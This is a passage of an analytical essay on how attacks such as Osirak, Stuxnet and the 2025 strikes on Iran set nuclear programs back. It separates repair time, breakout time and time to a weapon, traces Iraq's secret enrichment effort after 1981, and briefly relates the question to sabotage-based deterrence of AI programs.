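# How nuclear programs recovered after Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, and what this suggests for AI programs

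## What does it mean to set a nuclear program back?

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programs since the Second World War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) counts three targeted attacks up to that year: Allied-backed sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's 1981 air raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and Israel's 2007 raid on a suspected reactor in Syria. Iran has since become the main case. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second campaign in February 2026.

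Defenders of attacks on nuclear programs usually say that the attacks delayed the program by some number of months or years. The length of that delay now matters in AI policy too. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and that threat is weak if the victim can recover quickly.

A setback is the extra time a program needs to reach a stated goal because of an attack. Anyone who estimates a setback therefore has to choose a goal and guess when the program would have reached it without the attack. Most of the confusion about these cases comes from the choice of goal or from that guess.

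### From ore to weapon

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, called fissile material, which in practice is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the shortage of this material as the main constraint on building weapons. Because of this constraint, attackers have mostly targeted the places that make it.

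Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then chemically separating the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is well established, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. This route requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and losing either one stops new production.

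The uranium route is harder in principle but easier to spread across several sites. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) used in weapons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to up to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Anything from 20 percent upward counts as highly enriched uranium, or HEU. The state first converts its uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which spin very fast and push the heavier isotope outward. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades, where each stage enriches it further. Centrifuges are the most common method, though there are others, such as electromagnetic separation. Defense One's *How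 Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) notes that the same equipment can enrich uranium to 5 percent or to 90, depending on how the operators run it.

Most of the work in enriching uranium comes early. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 60 percent, the centrifuges have to remove about 988 of the other atoms, leaving 12. Reaching 90 percent means removing only about 4 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but published estimates show the same pattern. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, calculated that a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about two weeks starting from 60 percent material, five months from 5 percent material, and sixteen months from natural uranium. By those figures, about 97 percent of the work has already been done on a stock of 60 percent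 uranium, and destroying the centrifuges does not undo it.

After enrichment, the state still has to turn the gas into metal and shape the metal into parts. Weaponization, the work of turning weapons-grade material into a usable weapon, also requires explosives, a detonation system and electronics, and a weapon for a missile has to be small and light enough to fit on one. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, assumes that a state might make one device from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimates that producing finished metal parts takes 7–10 days from plutonium or HEU metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds of either, 1–3 months from plutonium still inside spent fuel, and 3–12 months from uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These estimates are for fast cases, in which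 every facility exists, the processes work, and the non-nuclear parts are ready.

What survives an attack also determines which steps toward a bomb matter. According to Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran*, Iran would need a plant to convert uranium ore into gas only if it could no longer use its enriched stock. If it could still use that stock, losing the conversion plant would hardly delay a first bomb.

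### Four clocks

Public debate tends to run together four lengths of time:

1. Repair time: how long until a given plant works again.
2. Time to regain the earlier output: how long until the whole program produces what it did before, at the old sites or at new ones.
3. Breakout time: how long the state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the building of the bomb.
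4. Time to a usable weapon: how long until the state has a bomb that it could set off or deliver.

Two weeks after the American raids of June 2025, Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* that commentators were answering one question and applying the answer to another. Their five questions were whether the raid was a great technical achievement, how much damage the whole air campaign did, how effective the American strikes were, whether Iran kept enough capability to produce a weapon, and whether it could rebuild its program on some timeline. They called the raid a technical triumph "without question", but that doesn't answer the other four questions. They judged the damage significant, measured by the time Iran would need to restore its program to its earlier state, but expected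 it to need less time to produce a weapon.

Two honest estimates of the same damage can easily differ if one measures the time until enrichment resumes and the other measures the time until output returns to its old level. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, suggested that Iran could have a few cascades spinning again within months, but it had been running more than a hundred before the attack.

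Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, noticed the same thing in the official assessments. Nephew (2025), in *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?*, observed that they dwelt on general damage and were vague about breakout time. By September he suspected that the biggest source of disagreement was that each assessment had its own benchmark for "reconstitution", the rebuilding of a capability after an attack. Nephew (2025), in *Iran’s Nuclear Reconstitution Options*, laid out four programs that Iran might rebuild toward:

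- a purely civil program with foreign-supplied reactors and fuel;
- a full rebuild of the old program, open to inspectors;
- a full rebuild closed to them;
- a "revamp", which gives up on civil-scale plants and keeps only what a weapons option requires.

A program that makes fuel for power reactors has to be far larger than one that makes a few bombs, so a state that revamps its program to drop the civil purpose never has to regain its earlier output. It can build smaller, deeper facilities that are easier to hide. Nephew went further and argued that Iran could probably make several crude bombs, perhaps too bulky for a missile, without significant rebuilding. The physicist James Acton drew the same conclusion a year later in Bateman and Acton's *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (2026): Iran would need many years to restore its program to its old size, but it does not need a program that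 large to make a bomb.

Breakout time can change a lot without any attack, because it is calculated from the number and type of centrifuges and the size and enrichment of the uranium stock. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the interim nuclear deal of 2013. The 2015 agreement lengthened it to about twelve months by capping the enriched stock and the number of working centrifuges. The calculation also usually covers only the plants that a state has declared to inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says this was true of the one-year figure, and adds that US officials had thought Iran more likely to use secret plants, a path analysts sometimes call "sneak-out".

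Nor does a short breakout time mean that a weapon is close. Just before the June 2025 strikes, by the Arms Control Association's account, Iran could have made material for several bombs within a week but would probably have needed up to six months to build warheads. A state can work on the material and on the other parts of the weapon at the same time, so the two tasks do not simply add up:

time to a weapon ≈ the longer of (time to get the material, time to make the other parts) + final assembly

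At the time of the 2015 deal, US officials estimated that Iran would need a year or more to produce the material for a bomb and one year for weaponization. They assumed that the two would run in parallel, so they estimated about one year in all.

### An invented program

We can use made-up numbers to see what follows from that formula. Suppose a country has one large enrichment plant and a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It could turn the stock into material for a bomb in 1 month. Making the other parts of the weapon would take 12 months from the day its leaders gave the order, and final assembly would take 1 more month.

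An air raid then destroys the plant. Rebuilding it will take three years, and getting back to full output will take a fourth. But the country can also use its spare centrifuges to fit out a small hidden hall in 15 months. It can then finish the enrichment there in 1 month if the enriched stock has survived, or in 10 months if it has to start from natural uranium. In every column, the leaders give the order on the day of the raid.

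| Months until... | No attack | Attack, stock survives | Attack, stock lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plant works again | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| output returns to its old level | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| material for one bomb | 1 | 16 | 25 |
| a usable weapon | 13 | 17 | 26 |

With the stock intact, one raid sets the program back by three years, four years, fifteen months or four months, depending on the row of the table. All four figures are correct. A government promoting the raid will quote one of the upper rows, and a critic will quote the bottom one.

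The bottom row also depends most on things the attacker may not know. If the other parts of the weapon take 24 months instead of 12, the country gets its bomb after 25 months with or without the raid, as long as its stock survives. The raid destroys a plant but doesn't delay the weapon, because the new hall is ready before the other parts are. The attacker would delay such a program more by hitting the weaponization work, which is smaller and harder to find.

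### Compared with what?

The "no attack" column is the counterfactual, the course the program would have taken without an attack. That course is given in an invented example, but nobody can observe it in real cases, where it depends heavily on whether the state was trying to build a bomb at all.

In the table, the leaders wanted the bomb immediately. Suppose instead that they would have waited five years before giving the order, and that the raid persuades them to give it at once. They would have had a weapon after 73 months without the raid, but now they have one after 17. The bomb arrives 56 months earlier, even though the plant is in ruins for three years. If they would never have given the order without the raid, there is no date to compare with, so "the raid delayed the bomb" has no definite meaning.

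Real states have been in this position. US intelligence assessed publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, even as its breakout time had shrunk to days. A state may want the ability to build a bomb for the leverage it brings. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes Iran's program as this kind of strategy, in which Iran threatened to go further and eventually provoked the attack it was trying to prevent. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer argued from Iraqi sources that Israel's raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. If that is right, asking how many years the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb wrongly assumes that Iraq already had a weapons program.

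Analysts usually avoid this problem by estimating how long a country would need to build a weapon if its leaders ordered one tomorrow. This is a sensible way to measure capacity, and it makes estimates from before and after an attack comparable. But it leaves out how likely the leaders are to give that order, which may be what the attack changed most.

A state that regains its old output after four years is also still behind where it would have been if its program was growing before the setback. But engineers keep what they have learned, which helps offset the loss. US officials acknowledged that a return to the limits of the 2015 deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but no longer to a full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

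### Capacity and intent

Outsiders can gauge a state's capacity to build a weapon by counting centrifuges, at least when inspectors have access. They have to infer its leaders' intent, and analysts can disagree about it even when they share the same evidence. Just Security's *Why War, Why Now?* suggests that Israeli and American analysts disagreed in this way before June 2025, with the Israelis concluding that Iran's intent to get a weapon had hardened over the previous year.

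Bombs reduce capacity, at least for a while, but they could either weaken or strengthen intent. Cancian and Park expected fear to hold Iran back, because scientists who have seen colleagues killed may not want to work openly, and a government that knows spies have penetrated it will struggle to recruit for a secret project. Kunal Singh, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described this kind of pressure as the real purpose of the strikes, which on this view are "more about punishment than denial". If so, whether the threat of further attacks convinces the leadership to give up matters much more than how long any one plant takes to repair.

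Acton thinks the opposite has become more likely. He reads the evidence as showing that Iran's previous supreme leader wanted the option of a bomb but had not decided to build one. Now that a second war has killed that leader, Acton no longer considers it safe to assume such restraint. He admits that he has no direct evidence that Iran has since decided to build a bomb, and there probably won't be any for some time.

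In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggested an explanation for both reactions. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up because starting again is expensive and suppliers no longer want to sell. A state that already has the whole production chain can rebuild faster, has invested more, and has powerful people at home with a stake in continuing, so an attack might even speed its progress toward a weapon. She expected mixed results for states in between. She called this a plausible hypothesis, and the three targeted attacks she had to draw on could hardly support a stronger claim.

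## How close was Iraq to a bomb when Israel bombed Osirak?

In June 1981 Iraq had an unfinished reactor and no enrichment plant. It had some highly enriched uranium, but slightly less than the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon. Its leader wanted a bomb but had not set up an organization to build one, though historians still argue over this. Physicists and governments have argued since 1981 over how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

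### The reactor and its fuel

Iraq had run a small Soviet research reactor since the late 1960s at Tuwaitha, about 25 kilometres from Baghdad. It had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Around the end of 1974, it began negotiating with France for a larger reactor. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) reports that Iraq first wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to sell one and instead offered a copy of Osiris, a French research reactor for testing materials, along with a smaller reactor. The French called the copy Osirak, and Iraq called the two reactors Tammuz-1 and Tammuz-2.

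The core of Tammuz-1 sat at the bottom of an open tank of water about 10 metres deep, so anyone standing above could see and count the fuel. The fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which a state could make directly into a bomb. But the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, because plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and fuel this enriched contains hardly any uranium-238. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to place extra rods of natural uranium in or around the core, irradiate them and then reprocess them. It had bought laboratories from Italy where it could have done some of the reprocessing.

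According to The Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor*, published later that June, the contract promised Iraq 72 kilograms of the 93 percent fuel, enough for three or four bombs. The French had tried to substitute Caramel, a fuel that they eventually enriched to only about 7 percent and that is useless for a bomb, but Iraq refused it. So they reportedly decided to ship about 12 kilograms at a time, take back each load before sending the next, and irradiate the fuel first to make it hazardous to handle.

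Inspectors counted the first load of fuel when it arrived in June 1980. *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), by Hans Gruemm, then the head of IAEA safeguards, lists 39 fuel assemblies holding about 12.5 kilograms of uranium. Israel said France had sent a second load just before the raid, but inspectors who took stock in November 1981 found only the original 39 assemblies.

One load held less than half of the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet reactor also had fuel, which the United Nations expert study *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983) put at about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent. If all of it was in Iraq by June 1981, the two stocks together contained roughly 24 kilograms of uranium-235. To use them, Iraq would have had to empty both reactors while they were under inspection and lose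 almost no uranium in processing.

### What the bombs hit

In April 1979, two years before the airstrike, Israeli agents bombed parts of the reactor core awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, damaging but not destroying them. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers and scientists who worked on the project. In September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Jeffrey Fields (2025) cites a CIA report that the jets hit only secondary buildings.

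On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s carrying sixteen bombs attacked the reactor in under two minutes. According to the United Nations group, at least three bombs hit the building. One broke open the containment, the shell around the reactor, and another went through the hole and exploded inside. The upper floor fell into the tank, the building flooded and its foundations cracked. Iraqi officials reported that three people died, including a French technician. Fields reports that ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian died.

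Experts disagreed about how badly the bombing had damaged the reactor's machinery. The UN group described the tank, pumps, control systems and electrical equipment as almost entirely destroyed. CIA analysts concluded in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the many components below ground had suffered little or no damage. Iraq later planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck for another reactor, which fits the CIA's account better. The UN group estimated that repairs would take at least five years, while the CIA estimated one to three years if the French did the work.

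The bombs also destroyed nearby offices and laboratories and damaged the part of the building that housed Tammuz-2. But Iraq kept the Soviet reactor, its stores of natural and depleted uranium, the Italian-built fuel laboratory and nearly all of the roughly 500 scientists, engineers and technicians at Tuwaitha.

All the French fuel survived as well, most of it under water in the pool of Tammuz-2. Iraq tried to turn this fuel into a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. The CIA analysts had thought that the raid prevented Iraq from diverting the reactor's enriched fuel until someone rebuilt Osirak. They were right about future shipments, but Iraq still had the first load.

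### How much plutonium could the reactor have made?

Published estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced range from about 1 to 25 kilograms a year, largely because they make different assumptions about where the operators would put the natural uranium. A cautious operator would use only vacant positions inside the core. Also surrounding the core with a "blanket" of uranium would catch many more neutrons, but it would be riskier because it requires new hardware in plain view.

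| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to make 8 kg | Position of the natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, low case | about 1 kg | 8 | inside the core |
| Iraqi estimate of 1979, in Reiter | about 2 kg | 4 | not given |
| IAEA staff, in the United Nations study | up to 2 kg | 4 or more | inside the core |
| French estimate, in Reiter | about 4 kg | 2 | not given |
| Israeli estimate, in Reiter | about 8 kg | 1 | not given |
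| CIA, high case | up to 10 kg | 0.8 | blanket around the core |
| Gruemm | 8–16 kg | 0.5–1 | core and blanket |

The years are the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms divided by the yearly output, assuming that the reactor runs intensively and nobody interferes. The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, estimating in 1981 that one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years even if Iraq evaded every inspection. The high estimate of 25 kilograms comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in 2004 and whom Reiter set out to rebut.

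The reactor's power is also disputed. In its official case for the raid, Israel gave Tammuz-1's thermal power as 70 megawatts, the same as the French reactor it was copied from. The IAEA put it at 40 megawatts and said that Iraq's climate kept the reactor from running higher without substantial changes. Plutonium output rises roughly with power, so this may explain part of the gap between Israel's plutonium estimate and the lower ones.

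Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged reactor in 1982, sided with the sceptics. The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely* reported that Wilson judged the reactor unsuitable for making enough plutonium for weapons and thought Iraq would need another nine years to develop a weapon if it wanted one. His estimate covers the whole process of developing a weapon, so it can't be compared directly with the years in the table. In a later statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy, Wilson went further and called the Iraqi program before 1981 peaceful. Inspecting the bombed reactor could support his judgment about the hardware, but he could not have learned Saddam Hussein's intentions from it.

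### Could Iraq have hidden it?

A paper by IAEA staff, which the United Nations reprinted with its study, described what Iraq would have had to do to make plutonium secretly inside the core. After each inspection, the operators would have had to rearrange about 35 fuel assemblies and insert about 20 assemblies of natural uranium, each a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. Before the next inspection, they would have had to remove the uranium assemblies, which would by then be intensely radioactive, and carry them in heavy shielded flasks to a hiding place. Then they would have had to return the fuel to its normal pattern.

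With monthly inspections, the operators would have to do this twelve times a year. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would take about 500 uranium assemblies and 100 fuel replacements, or about 1,200 movements. Automatic cameras would be taking a picture every few minutes. The operators would also have to falsify their logs and explain why the reactor was using three or four core loads a year. They would be working alongside French technicians, who were to manage the reactor until 1989.

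The IAEA was defending its own reputation, and some of the inspection measures it described were still only planned. It had not yet finished the detailed arrangements for inspecting Tammuz-1 or installed the cameras. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, Roger Richter complained that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976 and that they had to give notice. The agency replied that Iraq had accepted French and Swiss inspectors too, but the French inspector's visit it cited took place five months after the raid. Iraq also kept inspectors out for a time after its war with Iran began, though they found all the fuel in place when they returned in January 1981.

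CIA analysts had less reason to overstate the inspectors' abilities, and they also "strongly" believed that Iraq would have found it very difficult to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing, so a secret version of the fast route is hard to believe. The slow route inside the core is easier to argue for because it needed no new structure, but it required years of luck.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, also claimed that Iraq had a hidden laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, and later changed the depth to 4 metres. Gruemm identified the supposed laboratory as the vault for the control-rod machinery, where a thick slab of concrete and steel would have made plutonium production impossible.

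### What did Saddam Hussein want?

Saddam was fairly open about wanting nuclear weapons. In September 1975, when he was vice president, he called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

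Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later published a memoir, wrote that Saddam ordered his nuclear staff in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. But Hamza is an unreliable source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had defected, called him a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had co-written an article with him came to think he exaggerated.

Other Iraqi scientists remember much less activity. Imad Khadduri told the BBC that before the raid they were "only dabbling with some calculations", Ynetnews reported. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran the weapons program, insisted to UN inspectors that Iraq had followed every safeguards rule at the reactor, according to Physics Today (1992). Both men had reasons to play down what they had done. Still, Saddam had jailed Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, for protesting against the arrest of another senior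 scientist, which would be surprising if Saddam was in a hurry to get a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other scientists after 2003 and concluded that the program was in a state of "drift" just before the raid. She called Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability "both directionless and disorganized". A weapons effort would have needed larger facilities outside the inspectors' view, steadier political direction, and a budget and organization that Saddam had not provided.

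The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* argues that Iraq's program made critical progress from 1979. Both this account and Braut-Hegghammer's can be right, since Iraq was receiving reactor parts and fuel but had not settled how to get from them to a weapon. The CIA judged in 1983 that Iraq had no identifiable weapons program, but this adds little support to Braut-Hegghammer's account because Iraq had a secret program by then and the agency had missed it.

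### Israel's reply

Israel could accept much of this and still defend the raid by arguing that Saddam's aims were plain and that he could end the safeguards whenever he liked. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman, a former scientific director of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, argued that Iraq could modify the reactor in about six weeks and then make enough plutonium for one to three bombs a year. He conceded that inspectors would see the changes immediately. "But what could they have done then?" he asked. A state could leave the treaty on 90 days' notice. Gruemm accepted that detection deters a state only if it expects to be punished, and he left open whether punishment would follow.

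Begin's government also wanted to bomb the reactor before it started up. In a statement available in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, it said it expected startup in July or September 1981, after which bombing the reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. The French technicians installing the reactor didn't expect to start it until the end of the year. At a security cabinet meeting in October 1980, the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the chief of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned Iraq's ability to build a weapon.

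The fuel supply partly answers Ne'eman's question. By the CIA's figures, a reactor with a blanket would have used about six core loads a year to make at most 10 kilograms of plutonium, or less than 2 kilograms per load. Iraq had one load. To make enough plutonium for a bomb, it would have needed about five, or some 60 of the 72 kilograms of uranium in the contract. But that much fresh 93 percent enriched uranium is enough for two bombs without any plutonium.

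If Iraq had broken openly with the inspectors, its quickest route to a bomb would have depended more on how much French fuel it had stockpiled than on the reactor. Israel doubted that France would stick to staggered shipments, a reasonable worry about a supplier that wanted Iraqi oil and contracts. It also feared that a sympathetic country such as Pakistan might replace any fuel that France withheld.

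### Without a raid

If Israel had not bombed the reactor, perhaps the most likely outcome is that French crews would have started Tammuz-1 around the end of 1981 and helped run it as a research reactor for most of the decade. Reiter thinks France might have switched to Caramel fuel anyway once it was commercially available, especially under François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981 and wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. In that case, Iraq would have gained trained staff but no weapon material beyond the fuel it already held.

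If Iraq had secretly produced 1 or 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, it would have needed four to eight years without being detected to make enough for a first bomb, reaching that point between about 1986 and 1990. Reiter expects that inspectors or technicians would have caught the cheating and that France would have cut off the fuel. Iraq could have obtained enough bomb material sooner by cheating openly, but only if France had let several loads of fuel accumulate.

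Shortly before the raid, Iraq was also discussing a much larger power reactor with an Italian company. The CIA estimated in 1983 that this type, which runs on natural uranium, could begin to give Iraq significant quantities of plutonium in nine or ten years. Even without the raid, Iraq might have tired of the inspectors and turned to secret enrichment, as it did after the attack. Reiter accepts that possibility but thinks it would probably have happened later than it did.

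However Iraq got the material, it would still have had to build the rest of the weapon. Reiter points out that by 1991, after years of much higher spending, Iraqi scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core or the initiator that supplies the first neutrons. He therefore doubts that Iraq would have had a working bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

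## Did the raid drive Iraq into a larger secret program?

Israel's raid probably pushed Iraq into enriching uranium in secret, and sooner than it would otherwise have tried. By January 1991 several thousand people worked on the secret program, though they had not made enough highly enriched uranium for a single bomb. It is much less clear whether the raid hastened or delayed an Iraqi bomb. Much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists, who had reasons to present their program as a response to Israel.

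### Starting again, 1981–1986

Within weeks of the raid, State Department analysts thought it might have heightened Iraq's interest in eventually getting a weapon. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) quotes their intelligence assessment of 17 August 1981. They also thought the bombing had set Iraq back "temporarily" by limiting its access to material and technical help.

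In September Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist he had jailed. By Reiter's account, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret: "From today, that's our goal." Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would confirm everyone's suspicions. If Iraq stayed in, inspectors would go on certifying that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq worked on something else. Reiter also reports that the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their industrial sites, and to build walls that blow out in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

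Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, used Iraqi documents, interviews and his own work as an inspector to reconstruct what Iraq did after the raid. In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium. They ranked electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) first and gaseous diffusion second, and thought centrifuges were too difficult for them. The leadership approved the plan late that year.

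In EMIS, operators turn uranium into a beam of charged atoms and send it through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 bends a little more sharply than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used the method in the Second World War and later declassified much of it. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Iraq wanted to use the diffusion plant to enrich uranium to 3 or 4 percent, then use the EMIS machines to enrich it to weapons grade.

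Jafar ran the new effort from an office inside Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission. The office opened in January 1982 with at most several hundred staff, according to *Nuclear*, a volume of the 2004 Duelfer Report by the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that had searched Iraq for banned weapons.

Iraq also tried to replace the reactor. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France insisted on the low-enriched Caramel fuel and eventually declined to rebuild. Iraq asked French, Belgian, Russian, Finnish and Italian companies about putting a reactor underground. The Russians warned of huge costs, and another foreign firm thought intelligence agencies would probably find it anyway. In 1985, by its own account, Iraq began Project 182 to design its own 40-megawatt reactor, with a shell meant to survive a direct missile hit. A reactor of this type runs on natural uranium and could have made 8–10 kilograms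 of plutonium a year without foreign fuel. But it needed 30–40 tonnes of heavy water, which Iraq could not yet make. The project was still on paper when Iraq stopped it in 1988.

The enrichment work went slowly too. Jafar's group first separated uranium in January 1986, more than four years after the decision to start. The diffusion group spent most of those years trying to make a working barrier.

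### Why enrichment was slower, and easier to hide

Iraq bought Osirak as a finished reactor. French engineers built it and France supplied the fuel. Iraq itself would have had to move natural uranium in and out of the reactor unseen and then reprocess it. To enrich uranium, by contrast, Iraq had to design the machines, build them in quantity and keep them running, with engineers who had never done it before.

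EMIS machines are also extremely slow. By Albright's figures, each large separator planned for Tarmiya, the main plant, would have collected about 14 grams of uranium-235 a month if it ran as designed. At that rate, one separator would have needed about 80 years to collect enough for the 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that Iraq wanted for its first bomb. Iraq planned to install seventy of them, plus twenty smaller ones for the final stage. Each large separator's magnet weighed more than 50 tons, according to UN inspectors Davis and Kay in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

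But Osirak came with French technicians and fuel that inspectors could count, and Jafar's separators needed neither. The IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and didn't search other buildings, so his group could develop the separators at Tuwaitha, the same site as the reactors that inspectors visited. Some of the staff disliked working where Israel had already bombed, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

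The parts for EMIS attracted little attention. The method relies on magnets, vacuum equipment and electronics that export rules did not cover. Iraq ordered roughly shaped iron for its magnets from Europe and machined it to size at home. At Tarmiya, builders buried the power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant would use.

Iraq's program was easier to hide because hardly anyone abroad was looking for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which was known as a wasteful method that richer countries had given up. Davis and Kay say that governments, the IAEA and independent experts all made a major intelligence error by failing to consider it. Even after inspectors had begun to uncover the machines, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had used EMIS.

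### Bigger plants and foreign help, 1987–1990

The program expanded in 1987. In April Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of the capital, using only Iraqi builders. Osirak had been a single building with no spare. With two plants, one might survive if an attacker found and destroyed the other.

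Also in April 1987, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, set up a team to work out what a weapons program would require. The team's report led to Iraq's weaponization work, and in August 1988 Iraq began building a design and assembly complex at Al Atheer. Iraq later told inspectors that it had formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988, because by then it expected to have its own highly enriched uranium within a few years. It wanted the first weapon by the summer of 1991.

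Gaseous diffusion was failing. In August 1987 the group working on it, led by Mahdi Obeidi, moved from Tuwaitha to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and switched to centrifuges. Inspectors attributed the move to a feud between Obeidi and Jafar and to doubts about EMIS. Khidhir Hamza, an unreliable witness, said instead that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium in the laboratory and then failed to do it.

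Obeidi's group made little headway until August 1988, when German centrifuge experts travelled to Baghdad with designs derived from the European enrichment industry. H+H Metalform, a German company already supplying Iraq's missile and conventional arms programs, had arranged the contact. Over the next two years the experts provided classified reports, components and hands-on help, which Albright considers the key to Iraq's progress with centrifuges. By the end of 1990 Obeidi's group had a working centrifuge on a test stand. The group's official goal was a plant of 1,000 machines in 1994.

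Tarmiya fell at least a year behind schedule. Workers installed the first eight large separators between February and September 1990, and the machines broke down constantly. In November, their best month according to Iraq's first declaration, they ran at about 5 percent of their design output. By Albright's totals, Tuwaitha and Tarmiya together produced about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly all of it enriched to well under 10 percent. This uranium contained only about 70 grams of uranium-235, or half a percent of what Iraq wanted for its first bomb.

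### The crash program

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and mid-month Kamel ordered his scientists to build a bomb within six months. They had no weapons-grade uranium of their own, so they planned to take the IAEA-safeguarded fuel from the research reactors.

That stock was larger than it had been in 1981. Iraq still had the French fuel that had survived the raid, and it now held about 27 kilograms of 80 percent enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. All this fuel had contained about 33 kilograms of uranium-235 before irradiation, compared with roughly 24 in June 1981. Iraq now had more than the IAEA's planning figure for one weapon.

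Iraq planned to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich the Soviet-supplied part further in a cascade of about 50 centrifuges, and turn the result into metal. Engineers converted a French-supplied laboratory at Tuwaitha for the extraction and had it ready just before the American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. By then they had cut the ends off one fuel element but had not extracted any uranium. Extracting it from the whole stock would have taken almost six more months. The centrifuge group did not expect to feed gas into its cascade before July, and the UN embargo had cut it off from parts it could not make itself. According to Hamza, the designers had begun to calculate whether a bomb would work with uranium enriched to less than 90 percent.

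### How far was Iraq from a weapon in January 1991?

The answer depends mostly on whose uranium Iraq would have used. These dates, all from Albright, assume the 1991 war had not stopped the work.

| Route | What it would have given Iraq | Earliest date | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
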